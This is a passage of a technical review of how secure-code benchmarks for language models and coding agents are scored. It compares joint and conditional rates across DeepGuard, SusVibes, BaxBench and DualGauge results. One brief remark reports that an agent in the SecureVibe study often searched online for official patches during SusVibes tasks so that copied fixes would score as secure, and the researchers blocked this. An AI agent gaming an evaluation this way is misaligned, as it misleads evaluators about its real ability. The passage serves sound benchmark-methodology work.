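*DeepGuard* uses the joint rate as its main metric and the conditional rate as a diagnostic, on the stated grounds that the conditional rate isolates security knowledge from problem-solving ability. The paper's ablation, an experiment that removes or replaces one component at a time, can test this claim. If the claim were right, removing security training should greatly lower the conditional rate, while damaging the model's general ability should barely change it.

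| Seed-Coder-8B | Correctness rate | Conditional rate | Joint rate | Unsafe-success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 84.88% | 72.77% | 61.76% | 23.12% |
| Full DeepGuard | 86.59% | 93.21% | 80.71% | 5.88% |
| Without the stability loss | 74.12% | 98.49% | 73.00% | 1.12% |
| Without the security loss | 64.94% | 91.03% | 59.12% | 5.82% |
| Without guided inference | 84.76% | 72.52% | 61.47% | 23.29% |
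| With random token scores | 70.18% | 87.01% | 61.06% | 9.12% |

The stability loss exists to preserve the model's existing abilities. Without it, the conditional rate rose by 5 points to 98.49%, the highest figure in the ablation, while the joint rate fell by almost 8 points. Someone choosing between the two versions by the conditional rate would pick the one that fails a quarter of the time. A reading more favourable to the claim is that the security loss has a stronger effect without the stability loss, so the model learns more about security. The conditional rate is not enough to confirm this, because it would also rise if the model's drift had made most of the vulnerable programs incorrect.

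Removing the security loss produced the opposite pattern. The conditional rate fell by only 2 points, while the joint rate fell by about 21.6. The security loss therefore hardly matters when judged by the conditional rate, even though it is one of the most important parts of the method when judged by the joint rate. The unsafe-success rate barely changed (5.88% with the loss, 5.82% without), so almost all of its benefit comes as extra programs that both work and are secure. The paper's explanation is that guided inference still relies on the analyser, and an untrained analyser gives unreliable scores that disrupt program generation.

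This version still had some security training, since it was trained on secure programs. Its conditional rate is 18 points higher than the original model's, but a slightly smaller share of its programs are both correct and secure (59.12% against 61.76%).

The last two rows are the most informative to compare. Without guided inference, the trained model had almost the same rates as the original. The researchers then restored guided inference but replaced the learned token scores with random numbers, which contain no information about which tokens are secure. The conditional rate rose from 72.52% to 87.01%, but the joint rate did not improve, going from 61.47% to 61.06%. Correct but vulnerable programs fell from 23.29% to 9.12% of the total, which accounts for nearly all of the loss of correctness.

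One possible reason is that the analyser still controlled the strength of the push. If it gave low scores to the prompts that usually lead to vulnerable code, those prompts received the most noise, which broke the programs written for them. The scores would then contain information about which tasks are risky, but the effect would be to stop the model from completing those tasks. Chance in the random numbers could also have contributed, and the table has only one result for this variant. Either way, the conditional rate rose by 14 points with no gain in usable programs.

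The conditional rate is more informative when correctness barely changes. Adding guided inference with the learned scores changed correctness by less than 2 points and raised the conditional rate by more than 20. The joint rate also rose, by 19 points. Breaking programs cannot raise the joint rate, so the method did produce secure, working code that the model would not otherwise have written.

### Weaknesses outside the training data

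The claim about security knowledge matters most in the paper's test of generalisation, which uses 12 tasks covering four types of weakness absent from DeepGuard's training data. The paper's chart of the results shows only the conditional rate. This rate stays high on all five models, which the paper takes as evidence that the security knowledge transfers.

Wang and colleagues ran DeepGuard on the same four types of weakness, again with 12 tasks, and also published the other rates. Each cell gives the original model's rate, then the rate with DeepGuard.

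| Model | Correctness rate | Conditional rate | Joint rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder-3B | 80.0 → 70.3% | 91.6 → 100.0% | 73.3 → 70.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Coder-7B | 41.7 → 39.7% | 88.0 → 93.2% | 36.7 → 37.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-1.3B | 63.3 → 39.0% | 90.8 → 100.0% | 57.5 → 39.0% |
| DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B | 67.7 → 62.0% | 75.8 → 78.5% | 51.3 → 48.7% |
| StarCoder2-3B | 59.2 → 36.0% | 74.7 → 100.0% | 44.2 → 36.0% |
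| StarCoder2-7B | 47.5 → 33.7% | 98.3 → 86.9% | 46.7 → 29.3% |

DeepGuard improved the conditional rate on five of the six models but the joint rate on only one, by 0.3 points. Three of the conditional rates are 100%, but in two of those cases more than 60% of the programs did not work. These figures come from a rival team's rerun on a dozen tasks, so their exact sizes are uncertain. Still, the result is hard to call successful transfer, because a user would usually have done better with the original model.

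The opposite reversal occurs in the same experiment. The method of Wang and colleagues raised StarCoder2-7B's correctness on these tasks from 47.5% to 60.0%. The conditional rate fell from 98.3% to 81.2%, but the joint rate rose from 46.7% to 48.7%. A user would get slightly more programs that are both correct and secure, but also many more that are correct and vulnerable (11.3% of all programs, up from 0.8%).

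### Which rate other 2026 papers put first

Most of the 2026 papers considered here rank methods by the joint rate. Wang and colleagues do so because secure code is useful only if it also does what the developer intended. Gadey and colleagues also report it first and list the correctness, unconditional and conditional rates beside it.

Al Mamun and Uddin (2026), in *Secure and Functional Code Generation with Self-Evaluation*, chose the joint rate as their primary outcome. They also reported correctness and unconditional safety rates to show trade-offs, but their results tables have no conditional rate. They tested on CWEval, a benchmark of 119 tasks that checks both correctness and safety by running the code. CodeGuarder, one of the methods they compared, adds examples of vulnerable and repaired code to the prompt. Averaged over four open models, it raised the unconditional safety rate from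 54% to 60% but lowered correctness from 73% to 60%, and the joint rate stayed at about 52%. Dividing the average joint rate by average correctness gives a conditional rate that rises from 71% to 86%. A paper that emphasized the conditional rate could have presented CodeGuarder as a large improvement.

Two papers on reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding good answers, also combine correctness and security in one metric. *Learning to Generate Secure Code via Token-Level Rewards* (2026) uses the joint rate on CWEval, along with a separate security rate. *Secure Code Generation via Online Reinforcement Learning with Vulnerability Reward Model* (2026) uses an "Effective Safety Rate", which gives less credit for a secure program that does not fully work. On CWEval, this credit depends on the share of unit tests the program passes, so the metric is closer to a joint rate with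 partial credit than to the strict joint rate.

*SecureCodeRL* (2026) instead lists the share of programs that pass every test and the share with a clean security scan in separate columns. Its models rarely passed all the tests, so its training gives partial credit. As with SALLM, readers cannot calculate the joint rate from these separate scores.

*Improving Secure Code Generation with Category-Aware Agentic Retrieval*, by Abazar, De Carli and Tan (2026), is the exception. Their method adds short security advice to the prompt, and their primary metric is the unconditional safety rate. Their main benchmark, CyberSecEval, has no functional tests, so they could measure only security and how closely the code resembles a reference solution. They also ran the method on 103 CodeGuard+ tasks, for which all the rates are available.

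On Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, the unconditional rate rose from 62.57% to 64.36% while the joint rate fell from 62.13% to 59.22%, a loss of three programs, since the model wrote one per task. The mismatch was larger on DeepSeek-Coder-V2-16B, and in the method's favour. The unconditional rate, the paper's primary metric, stayed at 64.07%, while the joint rate rose from 34.95% to 44.66%, a gain of ten programs.

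## Comparing coding agents on the tasks they all solve: SusVibes

CodeGuard+ tests a model on one short program at a time. Developers now also give whole features to coding agents, which are models that read a codebase, edit its files and run its tests by themselves. In "vibe coding", the developer describes a feature and accepts the agent's work with little review. *Is Vibe Coding Safe?* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) introduces SusVibes, a benchmark that measures how often such work is secure.

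SusVibes consists of 186 feature requests from 100 open-source Python projects and covers 79 weakness types. Each request is based on a feature that a developer wrote with a vulnerability, which the project later fixed. Zhao and colleagues took the version from just before the fix and had an agent delete the feature's code. A second agent then wrote a request for the missing feature that did not mention security. The agent under test has to write the feature in a codebase that averages 236,000 lines. The reference solutions edit 175 lines on average.

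The tests come from the projects' own developers and average 67 functional tests and 3.5 security tests per task. Zhao and colleagues kept a task only if the vulnerable version passed the functional tests and failed the security tests, while the fixed version passed both. Five software engineers then looked for security tests that would reject a secure solution merely because it differed from the official fix. They rewrote such tests where they could, and the benchmark shrank from 200 tasks in an earlier version to 186.

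One task is to write the function that checks passwords in the web framework Django. Claude 4 Sonnet wrote a version that worked but returned immediately when a password was missing or unusable. An attacker could time the responses to find out which usernames exist.

A solution that passes the security tests avoids the project's historical vulnerability. Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) object in *SecureVibeBench* that an agent may introduce a different weakness that these tests would miss. Their benchmark of 105 C and C++ tasks adds a static analyser and puts correct solutions with new warnings in a separate "suspicious" category. The best agent they tested solved 23.8% of the tasks correctly and securely.

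### A joint rate called SecPass

Zhao and colleagues report two figures for each agent. FuncPass is the correctness rate. SecPass is a joint rate, the share of all tasks that the agent solves both correctly and securely, although its name suggests the share of solutions that pass the security tests.

The SusVibes evaluation covered four models in three agent frameworks, the software through which a model reads files and runs commands. Claude 4 Sonnet in the SWE-agent framework had the highest correctness rate, solving 57.0% of the tasks. Its SecPass, the share of all tasks solved both correctly and securely, was 11.8%. Dividing 11.8% by 57.0% gives a conditional rate of 20.7%, so 79.3% of its correct solutions were insecure. Mistaking SecPass for the conditional rate would put that share at 88.2%.

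The paper also breaks down the SWE-agent results by how many files the reference solution edits, which lets readers calculate the number of tasks behind each percentage.

| SWE-agent with | Tasks solved | Solved securely | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 69 | 24 | 37.1% | 12.9% | 35% |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 106 | 22 | 57.0% | 11.8% | 21% |
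| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 34 | 12 | 18.3% | 6.5% | 35% |
| Kimi K2 | 40 | 10 | 21.5% | 5.4% | 25% |

Claude 4 Sonnet solved three times as many tasks as Gemini 2.5 Pro and produced nearly twice as many secure solutions, but it had the lowest conditional rate of the four.

Newer models solve more of the tasks, but most of their correct solutions are still insecure. Le, Jang and colleagues (2026) ran four of these models on the same 186 tasks in *Secure Agentic Coding through Counterexample-Grounded Feedback*. The table shows each model's average rates over three frameworks (SWE-agent, OpenCode and Claude Code), with the conditional rate calculated from the other two rates.

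| Model | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 81.9% | 20.8% | 25.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | 68.8% | 20.3% | 29.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 62.5% | 19.0% | 30.4% |
| GPT-5.4 mini | 44.1% | 12.4% | 28.0% |

DeepSeek-V4-Pro ranks first on the joint rate but last on the conditional rate. The framework also has a large effect on results. GPT-5.4 solved 54% of the tasks in SWE-agent and 93% in OpenCode, where its joint rate was 28%. *Last Secure Code Benchmark* (2026), which tests six frontier models on 450 tasks, likewise found that their code usually works but is rarely secure.

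Scores from different papers are hard to compare, partly because the official fixes are public. An agent that copies the official fix scores as correct and secure even if it could not have written secure code itself. Wang, Peng and colleagues (2026) noticed in *SecureVibe* that their agent often searched online for the original patch while working on SusVibes, and blocked such searches.

### Two conditional rates, two sets of tasks

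Le and colleagues' results for SWE-agent alone show a more extreme reversal. GPT-5.6 Luna solved 71 tasks, 30 of them securely, for a conditional rate of 42%. DeepSeek-V4-Pro solved 162 tasks, 47 of them securely, for a conditional rate of 29%.

Luna's conditional rate may be higher because of which tasks it solved, not because it writes more secure code. DeepSeek's rate is an average over 162 tasks, and Luna failed at least 91 of those. If 30 or more of DeepSeek's secure solutions are for the 71 tasks that Luna solved, DeepSeek was at least as secure as Luna on those tasks. Its lower conditional rate would then come entirely from tasks that Luna failed.

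A conditional rate is a weighted average, and the weights differ between systems. Let a be the chance that agent A solves a given task, and let s be the share of A's correct solutions to that task that are secure. Summing over all tasks,

conditional rate of A = sum of (a × s) / sum of a

Each agent's conditional rate weights tasks by that agent's chance of solving them. Agents A and B can therefore have the same s on every task and still have different conditional rates.

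For example, suppose a benchmark has 50 easy tasks and 50 hard ones. Agent A solves only the easy tasks, and 20 of its solutions are secure, so its conditional rate is 40%. Agent B solves all 100 tasks, and its solutions are secure for 20 of the easy tasks and 5 of the hard ones, so its conditional rate is 25%. B looks less secure, although it has the same rate as A on the easy tasks and produces 25 correct and secure solutions to A's 20.

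It is unclear whether harder tasks on SusVibes lead to less secure solutions. For Claude 4 Sonnet, 20 of 87 correct solutions (23%) were secure when the reference solution edits one file, compared with 2 of 19 (11%) when it edits several. For Gemini 3 Pro, the proportions were almost the same, at 19 of 54 (35%) and 5 of 15 (33%). Either way, comparing the agents by their conditional rates alone is unreliable, because those rates don't show how the tasks one agent solved differ from those the other solved.

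### The secure share on commonly solved tasks

As a remedy, Zhao and colleagues keep only the tasks that every system in a comparison solves correctly, and calculate what share of each system's solutions to those tasks is secure. In the invented example, these tasks are the 50 easy ones, and both agents score 40%.

Agents behave partly at random, so a task may be in the shared set in one run but not the next. This does not bias the comparison if the two agents' runs are independent. Each task then enters the shared set with probability a × b, where b is B's chance of solving it. Over many runs, both agents' scores are averages with the same task weights, so the scores can differ only because of how secure each agent's solutions are on each task.

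On the tasks that all the models solved, the share of solutions that were secure was 30.4% for Gemini 2.5 Pro, 22.0% for Kimi K2, 21.4% for Gemini 3 Pro and 18.3% for Claude 4 Sonnet. Gemini 3 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet had the lowest shares, although they had the highest joint rates in SWE-agent. Gemini 3 Pro produced twice as many correct and secure solutions as Gemini 2.5 Pro (24 against 12), mainly because it solved twice as many tasks, but its solutions were less likely to be secure on the tasks both models solved.

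The joint rate matters more to a developer choosing an agent for varied work, because the share of secure solutions on tasks that every agent solves doesn't measure security on the rest of the work. The shared tasks are better evidence of whether one model's working code is more secure than another's.

These four percentages probably do not come from a single set of tasks. Kimi K2 and Gemini 3 Pro are only 0.6 points apart. On one shared set, a single task would make a larger difference than that unless the set had well over 100 tasks, and no agent in the study solved more than 106. The figures are more likely averages over several shared sets, perhaps one for each framework.

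Comparing only the tasks that both systems solve also works for an intervention, if the model before and the model after are treated as two systems. The hypothetical intervention that broke 25 of 60 working answers raised the conditional rate from 50% to 71%. But only 35 tasks had working answers both before and after, and the same 25 of those answers were safe each time. On these shared tasks the safe share is 71% both before and after, so the intervention produced no improvement. The intervention that repaired 20 unsafe answers keeps all 60 tasks in the shared set, and the safe share rises from 50% to 83%.

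Wang, Peng and colleagues applied the same restriction to find out why one model is more secure than another. They compared GPT-5.6 Sol with the smaller Qwen 3.5 35B only on SusVibes tasks that both had solved, and labelled whether each agent had planned for, coded against or tested for the particular vulnerability. Sol did all three more often. Across tasks, its lead in security correlated most strongly with its lead in protective coding (0.65), followed by planning (0.50) and testing (0.19). Without the restriction, some of these differences could have come from tasks that Qwen never completed.

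### Outcomes that exist only for survivors

Statisticians have met this problem in medicine and education. Suppose a trial compares a drug with a placebo for a dangerous illness, and doctors measure patients' quality of life after a year. They can measure it only in the patients who are still alive. If the drug saves some of the sickest patients, their low scores reduce the drug group's average, and the drug can appear to harm quality of life.

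This is called truncation by death. Zhang and Rubin (2003), in *Estimation of Causal Effects via Principal Stratification When Some Outcomes Are Truncated by "Death"*, stress that such an outcome differs from missing data. If a patient forgets to return a questionnaire, an answer exists that the researchers failed to collect, whereas a patient who died has no answer to collect.

Their solution builds on *Principal Stratification in Causal Inference* (Frangakis and Rubin, 2002), which sorts people into groups, called principal strata, by what would happen to them under each treatment. A person's stratum does not depend on which treatment they actually receive, so comparing treatments within one stratum compares similar people, unlike comparing everyone who survived. The same four strata exist for two coding agents.

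| Patients who would survive | Tasks solved by | Can the outcomes be compared? |
|---|---|---|
| With the drug or the placebo | Both agents | Yes |
| Only with the drug | Only agent A | No, it exists only for A |
| Only with the placebo | Only agent B | No, it exists only for B |
| With neither | Neither agent | No |

The tasks that both agents solve are the first stratum. An evaluator can identify them by giving each task to both agents and seeing which of them solves it. In an ordinary drug trial, each patient receives either the drug or the placebo, so nobody can observe which stratum the patient belongs to. Zhang and Rubin therefore had to derive upper and lower bounds for the effect in the first stratum. Similar bounds help when a benchmark publishes only totals.

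The analogy is imperfect in that a failed program still exists, and an evaluator can run security tests on it. But a program that does nothing may pass them, as Zhao and colleagues note, so the result is weak evidence of how secure the agent's code would have been if it had worked.

### Security advice in the prompt

The prompts for all the main SusVibes results already include a general instruction to follow best security practices and avoid common vulnerabilities. Zhao and colleagues tested two stronger prompts on Claude 4 Sonnet in SWE-agent. With "self-selection", the agent reads a list of weakness types, picks those relevant to the task and writes the code with them in mind. The "oracle" prompt gives the agent the weakness type the task is about, which a real user would rarely know.

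| Prompt | Tasks solved | Solved securely | Solved insecurely | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General reminder | 106 | 22 | 84 | 11.8% | 21% |
| Self-selection | 93 | 27 | 66 | 14.5% | 29% |
| Oracle | 103 | 28 | 75 | 15.1% | 27% |

Self-selection has the highest conditional rate, and the oracle prompt has the highest joint rate. This difference in ranking deserves little weight because the two prompts differ by only one secure solution. Self-selection has the higher conditional rate because it produced fewer working solutions, 93 against 103. Both prompts beat the general reminder on both rates, though by only five or six secure solutions.

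The earlier version of the paper, which had 200 tasks, reported less favourable results. Self-selection lowered the joint rate from 10.5% to 9.5%, and the oracle prompt left it unchanged. Correctness fell from 61.0% to 52.5% with self-selection and 56.0% with the oracle prompt. The conditional rate still rose, from about 17% to 18% and 19% respectively. Self-selection therefore did better than the general reminder on the conditional rate but worse on the joint rate.

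That version also tracked individual tasks from the general reminder to the oracle prompt. Each row in the next table is an outcome under the reminder, each column is an outcome under the oracle prompt, and the cells are percentages of tasks. (They add up to slightly more than 100, and the totals differ from the main results by less than a point.)

| | Then incorrect | Then correct, insecure | Then correct, secure |
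|---|---|---|---|
| **Incorrect at first** | 35.0 | 5.1 | 0.0 |
| **Correct, insecure at first** | 5.6 | 40.0 | 4.0 |
| **Correct, secure at first** | 3.4 | 0.0 | 7.3 |

The oracle prompt turned insecure working code into secure working code on 4.0% of the tasks. On another 3.4%, the agent had written correct and secure code under the reminder but wrote code that failed the functional tests with the oracle prompt. These changes nearly cancel, so the joint rate hardly changed.

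One of these losses is a task from Wagtail, a content management system. With the general reminder, the agent solved it correctly and securely in 81 steps. When instructed on security, it spent 4 steps on explicit security tests and only 72 on the feature, and failed.

The matrix also shows that the prompt broke a larger share of the secure solutions (about 32%, or 3.4 out of 10.7) than of the insecure ones (11%, or 5.6 out of 49.6), so these failures can't explain why the conditional rate rose. Without the repairs, the rate would have fallen from about 18% to 13%. It rose to 20% instead, so the oracle prompt did make some working code secure.

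On the tasks solved under both prompts, 51.3% of the total, the secure share rose from 14% to 22%. This is a larger improvement than in either the joint or the conditional rate, because the comparison excludes tasks where the hint broke a secure solution. It shows whether the hint makes working code more secure, but anyone deciding whether to add the hint to every request also has to count the broken solutions.

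Naming the weakness type may not help a model enough. Wang, Peng and colleagues gave a model hints at four levels of detail on their own training tasks. Naming the type barely improved security, while the most detailed hints, which included concrete attack inputs and the expected secure behaviour, improved it more. They also found that, among 166 working solutions by GPT-5.6 Sol on SusVibes, those with some kind of security testing were slightly less likely to be secure, but those with tests aimed at the actual vulnerability were more likely to be. The model may test more on harder tasks, so the first result does not mean that testing makes code less secure.

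Le and colleagues got better results by giving the agent feedback after it had written its code. Their system, FALCON, attacks the new code and sends any successful attack back to the agent, which revises its solution, for up to five rounds. Averaged over the three frameworks, the joint rate of the four newer models rose by 3 to 5 points and correctness rose by 0.7 to 2.5 points. The conditional rate also rose for all four, by 4.5 to 9 points, so both rates show an improvement.

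### How far the shared set can be trusted

The shared set can be very small. In the earlier version of SusVibes, Claude 4 Sonnet, Kimi K2 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all running in the OpenHands framework, produced secure solutions for 17.2%, 20.7% and 27.6% of the tasks all three solved. These percentages fit a set of 29 tasks out of 200, with 5, 6 and 8 secure solutions respectively. The paper called Gemini the most secure of the three, but by these counts it had only two more secure solutions than Kimi K2 and three more than Claude.

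This evidence is weak. Only tasks on which the two models have different security results help to compare them. In the case most favourable to Gemini, there were exactly three such tasks, and Gemini's solution was the secure one in all three. If the models were equally secure, one of them would come out ahead on all three a quarter of the time by chance. If there were more than three such tasks, Claude's solution was the secure one in some of them, and the evidence is weaker still.

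Adding systems makes the shared set of tasks smaller and easier. If four systems succeed independently, a task that each solves 90% of the time has a 66% chance (0.9⁴) of entering the set, while one that each solves half the time has only a 6% chance. The first task gets about ten times the weight of the second, even though each system solves it less than twice as often. The result describes security on routine work and may not hold for the difficult features where developers would most want a strong agent.

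Adding a system to the comparison can reverse the order of two others. Suppose agents A and B both solve 40 tasks, with 16 secure solutions by A and 12 by B, so A leads by 40% to 30%. If a weaker agent that solves only 15 of the 40 is added, the comparison shrinks to those 15 tasks. If A's solutions are secure on 4 of them and B's on 7, B now leads by 47% to 27%, although neither agent has changed. Comparing systems two at a time avoids this, because the tasks a pair both solve do not depend on which other systems are in the study. However, each pair then has its own set of tasks, so the results may not fit into a single ranking.

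Chance also affects which tasks are in the shared set. The software security company Endor Labs runs the *Agent Security League*, a public leaderboard based on the older 200 tasks. It repeated 20 tasks ten times and found that the joint rate of a single run had a standard deviation of about 3.4 points, and the correctness rate about 4 points. Most of the variation came from a few tasks near the limit of the model's ability, which are also the tasks most likely to enter or leave a shared set between runs.

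Conditional rates can vary far more than that. In the earlier version of the SusVibes paper, Gemini 2.5 Pro in SWE-agent had a correctness rate of 19.5% and a joint rate of 7.0%. Endor Labs' *AI Code Security Benchmark* lists the same model and framework at 20.7% and 4.5%. The correctness rates are close, but the conditional rates are 36% and 22%. Endor Labs' measures against cheating may explain part of the gap. But when a model solves only about 40 tasks, five fewer secure solutions lower its conditional rate by more than 10 points.

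Repeated runs would help with both problems. With ten runs per task, an evaluator can estimate how often each agent solves each task and how often its correct solutions are secure, then compare the agents using the same task weights. A task that an agent solves in three of ten runs would still count in the comparison, whereas with a single run it drops out whenever that run fails. More runs do not help with tasks that one agent never solves, and the only fair comparison on those tasks is the joint rate.

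## Security requirements and stricter code: BaxBench in 2026

The rates so far count a program as correct if it passes the functional tests. But a program can fail a functional test because it is careful. For example, a test may try to register a user with a five-character password that the program refuses. An intervention that makes code stricter then lowers the measured correctness rate, even if real users would lose nothing. This happened in an October 2026 experiment on BaxBench, a benchmark in which models write whole web applications.

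### Whole applications and three prompts

*BaxBench* (Vero, Mündler and colleagues, 2025) tests models on writing backends, the parts of web applications that run on a server, store data and answer requests. In each task, the model receives a specification of the requests the application must accept and the replies it must give, and writes the complete program. The benchmark has 392 tasks, which pair each of 28 scenarios, such as a service with registration and login, with each of 14 web frameworks (code libraries for building such applications).

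The evaluator starts the application in an isolated container and runs functional tests on it. It then attacks the application with exploits written by security experts. An exploit might try to read a private file or insert a command into a database query. An application counts towards the joint rate if it passes the functional tests and no exploit succeeds. Each scenario has only one to four security tests, and the tests across all scenarios cover 13 types of weakness.

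Vero and colleagues use three prompts. The first doesn't mention security, the second asks the model to follow security best practices, and the third, the oracle prompt, names the weaknesses that the exploits check. A real developer would rarely know these weaknesses in advance, so the oracle prompt serves as an estimate of the most that prompting could achieve. The following table shows the leaderboard results for Claude Opus 4.5, with the conditional rate added in the last column.

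| Prompt | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| No security reminder | 86.2% | 56.1% | 65% |
| General reminder | 84.7% | 66.1% | 78% |
| Oracle prompt | 80.9% | 68.6% | 85% |

Both safety measures rise with each prompt, but correctness falls. Compared with the general reminder, the oracle prompt adds 7 points to the conditional rate but only 2.5 to the joint rate.

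Von Arx, Mündler and colleagues (2025) checked BaxBench's tests in *AUTOBAXBUILDER* by having GPT-5 write new ones for the same 28 scenarios. The old and new functional tests agreed on 80.9% of solutions. The team examined the disagreements and found two faulty functional tests and two ambiguous specifications in BaxBench. Among solutions that passed both sets of functional tests, the new exploits succeeded against more than twice as many as the old ones did, partly because they included more attacks. The joint and conditional rates on BaxBench are therefore probably too high.

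### Requirements first, code second

In *Applying Security by Design at the Point of Execution*, Farinha (2026) suggests that models write insecure code partly because nobody tells them which security properties a program needs. Farinha gave models a list of security requirements before they wrote the code, but did not tell them what the exploits would test.

The requirements come from Farinha's own open-source security manual, and Farinha also built the software that selects them. The software matches words in the task description to groups of requirements, such as input validation, and returns their names without any example code. Domain experts have not reviewed the content, and the study does not check whether the selected requirements were the right ones. However, Farinha finalized both the manual and the software before first working with the benchmarks, so neither could be tuned to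 the tests.

The three BaxBench runs each used 28 scenarios, with one attempt per prompt. In the direct-call run, Claude Opus 4.5 wrote each application in a single reply. A separate agent had already fetched the requirements, dropped those it judged irrelevant and put the rest in the prompt. In the other two runs, the coding agent Claude Code, running Claude Opus 4.7, fetched the requirements itself and wrote the applications. One of these runs used FastAPI and the other used Flask, both Python frameworks.

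| Run | Prompt | Correct | Correct and secure | Correct and insecure | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct call, FastAPI | No reminder | 26 | 17 | 9 | 65% |
| | Requirements | 21 | 18 | 3 | 86% |
| | Oracle | 27 | 23 | 4 | 85% |
| Agent, FastAPI | No reminder | 23 | 16 | 7 | 70% |
| | Requirements | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |
| | Oracle | 22 | 20 | 2 | 91% |
| Agent, Flask | No reminder | 24 | 18 | 6 | 75% |
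| | Requirements | 19 | 16 | 3 | 84% |
| | Oracle | 18 | 15 | 3 | 83% |

The requirements raised the conditional rate in every run, by 9 to 20 points. But the number of correct and secure applications rose by one in the direct-call run and fell in both agent runs, by one in the first and two in the second. Both agent runs are therefore ranking reversals. Across the three runs, the number of correct but insecure applications fell from 22 to 9, while the number of correct and secure ones fell from 51 to 49.

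In the direct-call run, the requirements and the oracle prompt had almost the same conditional rate (86% and 85%), but the oracle prompt produced five more usable applications out of 28. Judged by conditional rates alone, the two prompts would seem equally good.

These runs are too small to rule out a gain in the joint rate. Farinha calculates that 28 scenarios give only about a 14% chance of detecting an improvement of 12.5 points, the oracle prompt's gain on the leaderboard. The three runs are also not independent confirmations, because they use the same scenarios.

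### Tests that penalise caution

With the requirements, the model in the direct-call run failed six scenarios that it had solved without them. Two of the failures were ordinary mistakes: a validator that rejected every valid expression, and a call to a library that was not installed. In the other four, the application was stricter than the task required:

- It refused to start with the 11-character secret key that the benchmark supplies.
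- It required passwords of at least 8 characters, while the test uses "pass1".
- It rejected a request that did not state the format of its data.
- It rejected a request with an unknown field.

The last of these happened in the login scenario. The specification gives a login request two fields, email and password, but the functional test also sends the user's name. One of the requirements was to reject unknown fields, so the application refused the login and failed the test. Without the requirements, the model had written a version that ignored the extra field, passed the functional test and withstood the exploits.

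Some of this strictness could cause problems for real users. If a company's phone app already sends the extra field, its customers can't log in to the stricter application. Nobody loses a useful feature when an application rejects "pass1", but the correctness rate counts both failures equally.

Farinha retested the agents' programs with longer passwords, a longer secret key and card numbers that pass the standard checksum, changing nothing else in the tests. With the requirements, the number of correct and secure applications rose from 16 to 20 on FastAPI and from 17 to 19 on Flask. Without them, it stayed at 17 on FastAPI and 19 on Flask. The starting counts differ slightly from the table because this comparison used a newer version of the benchmark. Because Farinha chose the new values after seeing the failures, the results are good evidence about why applications failed but weaker evidence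 that the requirements help.

The security tests don't give credit for the extra caution either. With the requirements, 16 of the 28 direct-call programs limited how many requests or resources a user could consume, and 5 locked an account after repeated failed logins. No program written without the requirements did either, and no exploit checks for these protections. Farinha found these protections by searching the programs' text, which does not show that they work. Conversely, in one scenario, none of the 41 selected requirements covered a search pattern that can overload the server, and the application failed that exploit with or without the requirements.

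Farinha proposes that benchmarks also report the share of applicable requirements that a program meets. This measure would count protections that a benchmark's exploits don't test, but someone would have to decide which requirements apply. If the developer of the intervention decides, the measure favours that intervention.

### Advice that raises the joint rate

Security advice does not always reduce correctness so much. In *Activating Latent Security Knowledge through LLM-Guided Risk Analysis for Secure Code Generation*, Xu, Wu and colleagues (2026) had one model predict which weaknesses the code for a task might contain, then added standard descriptions and countermeasures for them to the prompt. Like Farinha's software, the predicting model was given only the task. The results for Gemma 4 31B on BaxBench are below, with the conditional rate calculated from the other two rates.

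| Gemma 4 31B | Correctness rate | Joint rate | Conditional rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| All three languages, no advice | 65.9% | 33.8% | 51% |
| All three languages, predicted weaknesses | 62.0% | 42.2% | 68% |
| JavaScript only, no advice | 59.8% | 34.8% | 58% |
| JavaScript only, request for secure code | 54.5% | 34.8% | 64% |

The predicted weaknesses raised the joint rate by more than 8 points overall, although correctness fell by 4 points. On JavaScript, a plain request for secure code raised the conditional rate by 6 points but did not increase the number of usable applications. The studies used different models and languages, so they don't show which advice is better.

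Another way to avoid the conflict is to show the model what the tests expect. Liang and colleagues gave models a set of functional and security tests before the models wrote any code, then scored the programs with separate hidden tests. The joint rate rose by 19.3 points on average over nine combinations of model and benchmark, though it fell in two of them. If a visible test uses "pass1", the model has a reason to write code that accepts it, but requiring this may be a flaw in the test.

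### The DualGauge results

Farinha ran the same kind of experiment on shorter programs from DualGauge, a benchmark by Patir, Guo and colleagues (2025). Each task has functional and security tests. A secure and an insecure program can return the same output under attack, so a language model judges whether the attack succeeded, using the code and a record of what the program did.

Claude Code wrote programs for 59 Python tasks with and without the requirements.

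| DualGauge, 59 tasks | No requirements | With requirements |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 25 | 20 |
| Safe, whether or not correct | 26 | 46 |
| Correct and safe | 12 | 18 |
| Correct and unsafe | 13 | 2 |
| Conditional rate | 48% | 90% |

Before the run, Farinha chose the joint rate as the primary outcome. It rose from 20.3% to 30.5%, but the increase was not statistically significant. Eight tasks improved and two got worse, and a split at least that uneven would occur about 11% of the time if the requirements made no difference. The 95% confidence interval for the change runs from −0.4 to +21.9 percentage points.

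The unconditional safety rate rose far more, from 44% to 78%. With the requirements, the programs for 23 tasks newly passed all their security tests, but 17 of these programs failed at least one functional test. Farinha attributed 7 of these 17 failures to a requirement that the test did not expect, 4 to details the task never stated, 4 to problems in running the code and 2 to coding errors. Two of the 17 programs never ran properly, but they still raised the unconditional rate because the judge read their code and passed them on every security test.

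The joint result also depends on a repair to the benchmark. The DualGauge software had inserted a line in the wrong place, which stopped 22 of the 59 programs written with the requirements from starting. Before the repair, the joint count was 11 with the requirements and 12 for the baseline. The repair raised the count with the requirements to 18 and did not change the baseline's results. It seems justified, since the fault was not in the programs, but Farinha made it after the model had written the programs. The instructions to the agent had also been revised during trial runs that included 33 of the 59 tasks, which may have made the results somewhat too favourable.

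Unstated expectations cause failures on DualGauge even without security advice. Of the 15 functional failures that Patir and colleagues examined, 14 concerned the form of the answer, such as an unexpected output format or the wrong type of error, and one concerned the computation itself.

### Exploits that never finished

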